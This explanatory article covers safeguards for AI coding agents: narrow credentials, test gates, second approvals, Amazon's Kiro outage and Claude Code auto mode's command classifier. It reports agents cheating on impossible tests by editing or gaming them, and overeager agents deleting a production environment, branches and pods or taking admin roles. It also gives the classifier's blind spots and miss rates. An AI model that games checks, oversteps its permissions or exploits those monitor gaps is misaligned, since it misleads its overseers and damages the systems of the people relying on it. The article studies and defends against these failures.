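An app token with permission to write code and open pull requests lets the agent make the same push and, if the branch rules are satisfied, merge a pull request it has opened. The token expires after an hour, but if the app supplies new tokens automatically, the expiry may not interrupt the agent.

An agent with cloud credentials can bypass the repository. If its role permits, it can delete the running checkout service and its database directly, without a pull request for anyone to review. The team can prevent this by issuing the credentials only to workflows on the main branch, so that an agent working on its own branch gets none. The team can also allow the role to deploy a new version but not delete a database.

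Short-lived credentials help if someone steals one and tries to use it the next day. They help much less against a misdirected agent, where narrow permissions would help more. For example, an agent that gets its credentials at 2:00 p.m. can delete the checkout at 2:03, before they expire at 3:00.

### Why revoking a credential undoes nothing

GitHub or a cloud provider checks a credential when a request arrives. Revoking the credential makes later checks fail, but it does not restore a checkout service that the provider has already deleted or remove a commit that GitHub has already stored.

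Some effects of the agent's actions can continue after its key is revoked. If the agent pushed a commit that started a deployment workflow, the workflow keeps running because it has its own credentials. An agent with broad enough permissions might also have created a second key, which would still work.

Revoking a signing key prevents GitHub from verifying new commits with it, but older commits keep their "Verified" label because GitHub stores the result when it first verifies a commit. If someone stole the key, an engineer can't tell from the label which of those commits the thief signed.

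The shop should still revoke the agent's credential first, so that the agent doesn't repeat the deletion while people are repairing it. Then the team can use the logs to list the actions taken with the credential and repair the effects of each. It might revert the commit, redeploy the checkout and restore the database from a backup. Recovery is harder if the agent shared its credential with the team's normal deployment workflow. Revoking it would also stop the team from redeploying the checkout, and the team might not be able to tell the agent's actions from everyone else's from the logs. Giving each agent its own credential avoids both problems.

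## What passing tests show about an agent's code

Branch rules and narrow credentials control where an agent's code can go. To check whether the code works, most teams rely first on a test gate. A test runs part of the program on inputs somebody chose and compares the result with the result they expected. In the shop, a test might give the reformatting function the number "(212) 555-0147" and check that it returns "2125550147". A passing test shows only that the code behaved as intended on those inputs.

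### Two ways a test gate errs

A test gate can pass a faulty change or reject a sound one. The shop's gate passed a faulty change because none of its tests used a foreign number. It would reject a sound change if a test required a specific name for the function and the agent had chosen another.

Suppose 10% of an agent's changes are faulty, and the tests reject 90% of the faulty changes and 5% of the sound ones.

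| | 1,000 changes | 2,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 100 | 200 |
| Faulty changes that pass | 10 | 20 |
| Sound changes | 900 | 1,800 |
| Sound changes that the tests reject | 45 | 90 |

If the team makes twice as many changes with equally good tests, twice as many faults get through. The percentage of passing changes that are faulty stays at about 1.2%, so it doesn't show this increase. For only 10 faults to get through in 2,000 changes, the tests would have to catch 95% of faulty changes, or the agent would have to make half as many faulty changes.

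When a test fails, an agent typically edits its code and reruns the tests until they pass. This removes only the faults those tests can detect, so running them again before the merge will find little more. Assessing the quality of the resulting code requires a different kind of check.

### How maintainers judged code that had passed

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project's code) to review 296 pull requests by AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. The pull requests covered 95 problems from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The benchmark's automated grader runs tests on each proposed fix.

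Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR scored the models relative to that figure. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted would get 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

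The half of the fixes that maintainers rejected were not all faulty. Some were rejected for verbose code or for ignoring the project's conventions, which wouldn't require a rollback. Others did not solve the problem or broke something else, even though they had passed the tests.

The study also differed from ordinary work because each model submitted one solution and could not respond to comments. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

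In one respect, though, the benchmark's tests are better than many teams' own, because they include tests that a person wrote for the specific problem the agent has to fix. A team that gives an agent a new task has no such tests unless somebody writes them first. If the agent writes them, they may reflect the same misunderstanding as its code.

### Tests that reject sound code

METR found little evidence that the grader rejected valid fixes. Its maintainers reviewed 31 rejected fixes, covering 27 problems, and found valid fixes for only one problem.

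OpenAI found many more flawed tests when it audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, according to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of the problems. The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of the 138 and checked for something the description did not specify in 18.8%.

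In one of these problems, the agent had to make a diagram tool read the type hints in Python code. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the description, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another problem, the original pull request fixed three bugs and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

The 59.4% applies to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because models often failed them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, some of which may have tests that are too weak. An audit of often-failed problems would not find those tests.

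OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher confirmed 200 of them, while a separate review by software engineers confirmed 249. OpenAI estimates overall that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

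This audit also found tests that could pass incomplete work. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. The true share could be higher, because both reviews covered only tasks that the filter had flagged.

Teams probably have the same difficulty with their own tests. A weak test can go unnoticed for years, whereas people notice an overly strict one because good code keeps failing it. Overly strict tests are also common. OpenAI explains that people often write a test to check one specific change, not to define what any correct solution must do. An agent that reorganizes working code may then fail a test that only checks for the old arrangement, and it has to work out whether the test or the code is wrong.

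### When the tests contradict the task

An agent may also violate its instructions to make a wrong test pass. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often this happens. They altered the tests of two coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, so that no correct solution could pass. They told the agents to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, and counted every pass as cheating.

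The study covered four OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5), three Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1) and Qwen3-Coder. On problems adapted from SWE-bench with one expected value changed, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. When the tests contradicted one another, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50% and o3 in 49%. The cheating rate was much lower on short, single-file problems, where GPT-5 cheated in 2.9% of tasks with one changed value.

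These rates come from tasks that an honest agent could not pass, so they don't measure how often agents cheat in everyday work. They do suggest that a team should be suspicious when an agent passes a test that seemed impossible.

Newer models still cheat, though perhaps less often. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluations, reports cheating rates on impossible coding problems: 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for the later Claude Mythos Preview. When the models were told not to cheat, the rates were 37.5% and 20.0%. Anthropic's problems may differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so these rates are not directly comparable with ImpossibleBench's.

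Cheating has also disrupted METR's measurements of the length of tasks a model can complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose about tenfold, to over 270 hours, when cheating attempts were counted as successes, and that METR did not consider any of its figures for the model robust.

### More changes and less human review

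In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

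Two common signs of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted earlier changes declined slightly.

A team whose revert rate stays flat will still make more reverts if it makes more changes. At a 1% rate, it will revert 10 of 1,000 changes and 20 of 2,000, and some of those changes will have reached users first. At this company, reverts grew more slowly than output. He and colleagues estimated that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests. (The 1.8 differs from the raw 2.09 because it comes from a statistical model of changes within each developer's own output.)

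Counting reverts also underestimates the number of faults. Somebody has to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change. Nobody would revert the shop's phone-number code until they noticed the shortened numbers. Even then, an engineer might deploy a new fix, redeploy an earlier build or switch off the setting, and none of these creates a revert in the repository.

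The company's bug-fix pull requests grew faster, to 2.6 times their earlier number per developer. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. As a rough check, they looked at the week after developers merged AI-written changes. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier generally. The study found no sudden drop in quality, but it had no data on outages or other incidents.

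People also had less chance to notice faults before the merge. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer left a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Other studies differ on how often people review pull requests made with AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the typical rate for those with AI was 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI in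 the open-source projects it examined closed without explicit review.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review. In projects that did merge changes without review, 69% of agents' pull requests for tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. The rates for human authors were between 8% and 14%. The study suggests that projects skip review for changes they consider low-risk. An agent that loosens a test weakens the check on every later change, though changes to tests may look harmless because they don't alter the product. A team with little time for review should probably spend some of it on the tests.

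### Which safeguards researchers have measured

A team can keep its tests in protected files that the agent cannot edit, or run the original tests at the merge regardless of what the agent did to its own copy. Zhong and colleagues found read-only tests particularly effective with Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests, and less effective with models that could cheat in other ways.

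**Hidden tests.** When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary problems. A reasonable compromise would be to give the agent some tests to work with and hold the rest back until the merge. The team should limit what it tells the agent about a failed hidden test, since the agent could adjust its code to pass that test alone. Hiding tests also doesn't make them thorough. Models working on SWE-bench can't see the grader's tests, but METR's maintainers still turned down many of the fixes that passed.

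Zhong and colleagues also let agents flag a faulty task for a person and end the run. This cut cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tests from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. This option resembles the halt in a fail-stop design, except that the agent has to trigger it, so a team still needs a gate outside the agent's control in case it doesn't.

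Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on short problems with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on the SWE-bench version.

**Independent review.** METR's study shows that human reviewers can find problems that tests miss. It also shows that reviewers disagree, since they rejected about a third of the human fixes that projects had already merged. AI reviewers have been less reliable on complicated work. In ImpossibleBench, AI monitors detected 86–89% of cheating on the short problems but 42–65% on the SWE-bench ones. A monitor that looks for cheating may also miss an honest mistake, such as a forgotten country code.

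None of these studies measured how many faults are caught by trials on copies of production data. The argument for these trials is based on how databases work, and it is strongest for data migrations.

### Why a small test database says little about a migration

A data migration changes a database's schema (the definition of its tables and columns), changes its stored data, or moves that data to another system. Suppose the shop has repaired its phone numbers and now asks an agent to add a country-code column to its customer table, with a value required in every row. The agent writes a migration that works out each customer's country from their address.

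An ordinary test suite creates an empty database, adds perhaps 20 invented customers and deletes everything when it finishes. Many suites create the tables in their new form from the start, so they never convert an old row. Even a suite that runs the migration runs it on tidy data that somebody wrote recently to suit the current code.

The real table has 4 million customers and 12 years of history. Some rows have no address because an early version of the site did not ask for one. Others came from a shop the owners bought, which stored countries under different names. If one row in 10,000 has a problem of this kind, the table contains about 400 such rows, and each could stop the migration or receive a wrong country code. Even if the 20 test customers were a random sample, the chance of including any problem row would be about 0.2%. A 95% chance of finding one would require a random sample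 of about 30,000 rows.

Table size also affects how long the migration takes. At 1,000 rows a second, it converts the test table in 0.02 seconds and the real one in about 67 minutes. Some schema changes lock a table while they run, so customers might be unable to log in or place orders for over an hour. The tests would pass whether or not the migration locks the table, because a lock on the test table would be too short to notice.

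The shop stays open during the migration, so servers still running the old program may add customers without a country code. If the database already requires a country code, it will reject those customers. If it doesn't, the migration may miss them. Tests that run with no other users on the system can't reproduce either problem.

Running the migration on a full copy of the production database would reveal the 400 problem rows and give a realistic estimate of how long the migration will take, which is why engineers rehearse large migrations this way. The rehearsal would not reveal the conflict with the old servers unless the team also simulated traffic. The copy needs protection too, since it contains real customers' details. The agent's credential should work only on the copy, and the team should disconnect the copy from the email system so that a trial can't send messages to real customers.

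## Permissions and second approvals in Amazon's outages

An agent whose credential works only on a copy of a system cannot delete the original. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, reportedly let an AI agent work on a live system with permissions broad enough to delete it. Customers lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows what they spend on AWS. Three months later, Amazon's retail site had a series of much larger outages, and the company tightened its rules for changing critical systems.

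### Two accounts of the Kiro incident

The agent was Kiro, a coding tool that Amazon launched in July 2025 and also sells to customers. The Financial Times first reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, says engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment here is the set of cloud resources a program runs on, such as servers and network settings.

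Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the event extremely limited and said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

| | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon | Still unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" | When the interruption began and ended |
| Kiro's action | It chose to delete and recreate the environment | Not addressed in the blog post | What the engineers asked for and which commands Kiro ran |
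| Approval | The engineers did not need a second person's approval | Kiro asks its user before acting, by default | Whether Kiro asked, and what the engineer answered |
| Second incident | It involved another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | It did not affect AWS | What it disrupted |

An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the second incident happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the two sides may be describing the same event but disagreeing about which part of the company it happened in.

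The extent of the first incident is also unclear. Amazon said it affected one of 39 regions, and told reporters that this was one of its two regions in mainland China. But Quinn (2026), a consultant on AWS costs and a frequent critic of the company, wrote in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Cost Explorer went down for all of AWS's separate mainland China section. He also wrote that Kiro had used CloudFormation, an AWS service that creates and deletes groups of cloud resources from a template. That would explain how an agent could remove so much at once, but he gave no source for the claim.

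Deleting and recreating an environment can be sensible in staging, where an hour of downtime is acceptable. In production, it takes the service down until the new environment works and leaves no running older version to return to. It is safer to build the new environment next to the old one, move traffic across, and delete the old one only after the new one has run well for a while.

### How the agent got its operator's permissions

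Despite the argument over blame, the two accounts largely agree on the mechanism. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The sequence was probably this:

1. A misconfigured role gave the engineer more access to production than AWS intended.
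2. The engineer started Kiro, which received the same access.
3. Kiro tried to delete the environment. AWS checked whether the role permitted this, and it did.
4. The change went ahead without a colleague's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

Branch protection would not have helped, because it covers only changes to a repository.

Kiro's request for permission is a weaker safeguard than a colleague's approval because it goes to the person who started the agent, who can also configure which actions need it. If Kiro requests permission by default, as Amazon says, the engineer either approved the deletion or had configured Kiro to proceed without approval. One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that Kiro did not request permission.

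Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of its developers to use Kiro every week. Amazon has a point, because if most engineers use an AI tool, one will have been in use before many outages that it did not cause. Finding out whether the tools make outages more likely would require comparing failure rates with and without them, and Amazon hasn't published that comparison. But if the Financial Times's sources are right, "coincidence" describes this case poorly, because Kiro chose the action that took the service down.

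Amazon is more convincing when it says that a person with the same role could have made the same mistake. Companies often give engineers broad permissions for emergencies and rely on them to use those permissions rarely. But an agent may use any permission that seems to help with its task. AWS warns in its security guidance that an agent with excessive privileges can do more unintended damage than a person because it works faster and at a larger scale.

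In November 2026 Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, wrote that an agent should "at most" inherit its operator's permissions, and should often have far fewer, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'*. Kiro appears to have stayed within that upper limit, since it had exactly its operator's permissions, but following the advice to grant fewer would have prevented the outage. An agent that repairs a cost-reporting page might need to read logs and deploy a new version, but it probably never needs to delete the environment.

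Giving agents narrower permissions is easier if they have their own identities, though someone still has to remove the permissions each agent doesn't need. Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register that each of Amazon's agents has its own identity and the logs record that it acted on behalf of a named person, who remains responsible (relayed in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). In December 2026 AWS announced IAM for Agents, a product for its customers that gives each agent its own identity and credentials (Kelly, 2026, *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines*).

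A team can also enforce rules on each action from outside the agent. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes an AWS service, still in preview, that blocks agents' tool calls if they violate approved policies. A team can see which past calls a new rule would have blocked before adopting it. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026), Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that large companies run agents on several clouds and platforms, so one provider's controls cover only some of those agents. Van der Hout also said that a customer that gets its infrastructure, agents and security controls from one provider still needs a way to test independently that the controls work.

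Brandwine described a failure much like the one at AWS, though Hembree does not connect the two. An agent asked to upgrade a database may become fixated on deleting and recreating it. Brandwine said that explaining why this would cause an outage worked much better than just forbidding it. Such explanations seem worth adding as a supplement to narrow permissions, but not relying on alone, since stricter instructions did little to stop GPT-5 from cheating on Zhong and colleagues' harder problems.

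### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website*. Business Insider described internal documents about the outages, and Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives the reported figures for two of them:

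- On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. Amazon counted about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders.
- On March 5, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Amazon lost about 6.3 million orders, more than 50 times as many as on March 2.

The number of "lost orders" is presumably an estimate based on the orders Amazon would normally have expected, and some of those customers may have ordered later. At the time, Amazon blamed the March 5 outage on a software deployment.

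According to the documents that Business Insider described, another weakness was that a single operator at Amazon could make a configuration change with wide effects without automated validation. Knight Capital had a similar gap in 2012.

Reporters and Amazon disagreed about the role of AI. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting on March 10. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents reviewed at the meeting had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the damage to its own systems, which had let the engineer's error spread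 too far.

These statements can both be true. Amazon was describing a few outages from a single week, while the deleted reference concerned a pattern over several months. "AI-assisted changes" is also a broader category than "AI-written code", since it could include a change that a person typed on an AI tool's advice. Without the internal reviews of the earlier incidents, outsiders can't tell how much AI contributed to them.

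The wiki case also shows the limits of restricting an agent's permissions. The engineer made the change, so it could have happened even if the tool that gave the bad advice had no access to production. A safeguard against this has to check the change, regardless of who or what proposed it.

### The 90-day reset and the dispute over senior sign-off

Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect ordering, payments and other parts of shopping. Engineers who changed these systems during the reset had to get a second person's review, document the change in an internal tool and pass automated reliability checks. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, called this "controlled friction".

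The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change, and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated the claim. Amazon told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that it did not require senior sign-off, and said in its own post that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. Some later commentary, including Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, still presented the rule as fact.

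Amazon's denial is compatible with the reset, which covered certain systems whether or not anyone had used AI to change them. Treadwell's email may have proposed a rule that Amazon then dropped or never put into force. The reported rule would have been hard to apply anyway, because an engineer who asks an AI tool a question and then types the change by hand leaves little trace of AI assistance. That is roughly what happened in the wiki case. A rule based on the system and the type of change is easier to enforce.

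The 90 days would have ended around early June. Amazon does not appear to have published any results, or to have said whether it extended the reset or kept the second review. In a June interview, Brandwine criticized repeated human approval, and the AWS announcements in November and December focused on permissions and automated rules. But AWS is a different part of the company from the retail teams, so these statements don't show what those teams decided.

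In October, Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, shared a memo that called counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" as measures of engineers' work. Likewise, a count of second reviews completed under the reset would not show how many bad changes the reviewers stopped.

### What a second approval can catch, and what it costs

A second approval is most useful when the danger is visible in the request. A colleague who read "delete the production environment of Cost Explorer" would probably have asked why, even without knowing the code. A second person can also notice that a change targets the wrong system or comes at a bad time, such as just before a big sale. AWS added mandatory peer review for production access after the Cost Explorer incident.

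A second approval works less well when the reviewer and the person making the change rely on the same wrong information. Suppose a reviewer normally catches 70 of every 100 faulty changes. If 50 of the 100 come from an outdated wiki page that the reviewer also trusts, the reviewer might miss all 50 and catch 35 of the rest, so 65 faulty changes would get through instead of 30. Automated validation could catch some of them, because it can test a new setting against the live system's requirements.

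Reviewers also get worse with repetition. Brandwine compared them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones, and said that people repeatedly asked to approve agents' actions are soon "doing a poor job". He offered no measurements, and Hembree notes that Amazon has a commercial reason to argue against human checkpoints, since it sells services for running large numbers of agents. The argument is still plausible, especially for frequent approvals of small actions. An engineer who approves two deletions a month is less likely to become careless.

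The main drawback of second approvals is the time they take. If each of Amazon's 335 critical systems had 10 changes a week and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take about 840 hours a week, or the full working time of 21 engineers. If only one change in 20 needed a second person's approval, that would fall to about 42 hours. Automated checks on single commands, such as those in Claude Code's auto mode, could help decide which changes go to a person.

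Amazon was cutting staff while it added these reviews. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* reports that the company cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January, and that several engineers said the cuts had left them handling more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts led to more disruptions. Quinn objects that peer review depends on the kind of people Amazon has been laying off, and a hurried reviewer may approve a change without reading it closely.

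A second approval can also prolong an outage if the engineer on call has to wake a colleague before fixing anything. Teams can let one person make a few rehearsed repairs alone, such as redeploying yesterday's build, and review them the next morning. An agent should not be able to use that exception to delete an environment, even if it describes the deletion as a repair.

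## How Claude Code's auto mode stops commands before they run

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked the developer for approval before most edits and commands. In late March 2026, Anthropic released a preview of auto mode, in which a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews commands in the developer's place. Auto mode is now the default for new sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor.

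### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates are consistent with approval fatigue, described by Amazon's Eric Brandwine, in which people take less care as requests repeat. They don't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless.

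Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

Combining the two would have helped very little, because the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. The testers were working in a test environment, though, and might have been more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also did not report how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the 89% is weak evidence of how auto mode handles others.

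### The incidents behind auto mode

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehavior. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches from a shared repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to run migrations against a production database. Anthropic describes these agents as "overeager" because they were trying to complete the task but went beyond what the user had authorized. The same description fits Kiro, which reportedly deleted a production environment at AWS.

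Anthropic says auto mode has since blocked some serious mistakes at the company. During one long session, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing, chose a role with full administrative control.

### What happens to one command

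Suppose the shop's engineers restored the damaged phone numbers and kept the original ones in a production table called `customers_backup`. Weeks later, the owner asks Claude Code to "clean up after the phone-number fix", and it proposes a command that would delete that table.

Claude Code first compares the command with fixed rules that the developer or company has written. A "deny" rule blocks a matching command, an "ask" rule makes Claude Code ask the developer, and an "allow" rule normally lets the command run at once. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to permit almost any program, because they would leave the classifier with little to check.

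If no rule matches, Claude Code allows most read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. Developers can review those edits in Git. A command that deletes a database table fits neither category, so it goes to the classifier.

The classifier gets the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's commands, but neither the agent's explanations nor the output of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Removing the output protects the classifier from malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages.

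In the March design, the classifier first produces a quick yes-or-no result, erring towards blocking. If that result is to block, the classifier processes the same material again, this time with reasoning before the final decision.

By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, production migrations, and the deletion of stored data that the agent did not create in that session. An explicit request can override many of these rules, but Anthropic requires it to describe the exact action. For example, "Delete the `customers_backup` table from production" would probably be enough to let the agent delete that table. "Clean up after the phone-number fix" does not mention the table, so the classifier should block the deletion.

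A developer can also set limits in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The classifier rereads the conversation for each check, so a limit can be lost if Claude Code shortens the conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

The defaults do not suit every team. In March they blocked pushes directly to the main branch, but the November documentation lists such pushes as allowed. If a team automatically deploys every commit on its main branch, an allowed push could release new code to customers. The team can prevent this with GitHub's branch protection, which still applies, or by having Claude Code ask before pushing.

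### What a command's text does not reveal

The classifier does not receive the output of commands, so it may lack relevant facts, such as a query result the agent might have seen showing that `customers_backup` holds the only copy of some country codes. Anthropic has addressed one such case by having Claude Code check for uncommitted work before a command that would discard it, and tell the classifier whether there is any.

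*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a more general approach: run the command in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment) and give the approver a report of its effects. In one test, the user asked for a migration command that also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it because the user had requested exactly that command. The approver given the report blocked it after seeing that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB in the sandbox. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration.

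The report added little delay, and the median approval took 3.2 seconds. But a small test database is much easier to copy than the shop's real one, and a sandbox can't fully reproduce a command's effects on outside services.

### After a refusal

When the classifier blocks a command, Claude Code tells the agent why, usually by naming the rule, and the agent continues working. Anthropic instructs the agent to look for a safer method and not to work around the block. What happens after repeated refusals depends on whether a person is present. In November 2026, Anthropic's documentation gave these conditions:

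| Event | With a person at the terminal | In an unattended run |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal | The command does not run, and the agent continues | The same |
| 3 refusals in a row, or 20 in total | Auto mode pauses, and Claude Code asks the person | The command does not run, and the agent continues |
| 10 responses in a row with no decision from Anthropic's server | The agent's turn ends with a warning | The run ends with an error |

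In March, an unattended run ended after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total. Under the newer rule, one mistaken block no longer wastes hours of useful work by ending the run. But an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions can also continue, and each attempt is another chance for the classifier to allow one by mistake. A team that runs agents overnight may want to count refusals itself and end the run after a few.

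Like a fail-stop design, auto mode checks actions from outside the agent and denies an action when the classifier gives no usable answer. However, a refusal stops the command but not the agent, so an unattended agent may still finish and report success after 20 of its commands have been blocked.

In November Anthropic (2026) also added a setting that denies any action that would otherwise wait for a person's approval. This keeps a session from waiting all night for an answer, but it lets the agent continue without the denied step.

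### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier in two ways, with the quick check alone and with the full process:

| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | Full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Unwanted actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Unwanted actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

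The slower check reduces false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but lets through more than twice as many unwanted actions. This tradeoff makes sense for everyday coding. For production databases, a team might prefer the extra false alarms, and can get a similar effect by having Claude Code ask before running any command that touches those databases.

At a miss rate of 17%, auto mode would let 17 of every 100 attempted destructive actions run. If each attempt were independent, an agent that made four would have about a 53% chance of getting at least one through.

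The estimate is rough because it rests on about nine misses among 52 actions. Even if those 52 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also has other weaknesses:

- Anthropic collected the actions from sessions where an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it later. Mistakes that nobody noticed are missing.
- Not all of the overeager actions were necessarily destructive, and the miss rate for deletions alone may be different.
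- Anthropic used the same 52 actions to tune the quick check, which may make the results look better than they would on new cases.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. This may explain why auto mode did better in the experiment with paid testers, where the commands were clearly dangerous.

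Anthropic has since improved the classifier. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, its miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. Those attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% can't replace the 17% as an estimate of how often the classifier misses honest mistakes.

False alarms matter too, because a person may review the blocked actions. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, auto mode would block about eight of them along with 40 harmless ones. Someone who reviewed those 48 blocks would find most were mistaken, and might start approving the blocked actions out of habit.

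Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

### When stopping makes things worse

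Blocking one command is safe if the system works without it. But if the command is part of a longer change, blocking it can leave the system half changed. Suppose the owner asks the agent to rename the `phone` column in the customer table to `phone_number`, and the agent plans six steps:

1. Pause the program that texts delivery updates to customers.
2. Back up the customer table.
3. Rename the column.
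4. Deploy the version of the shop's software that uses the new name.
5. Test a login and an order.
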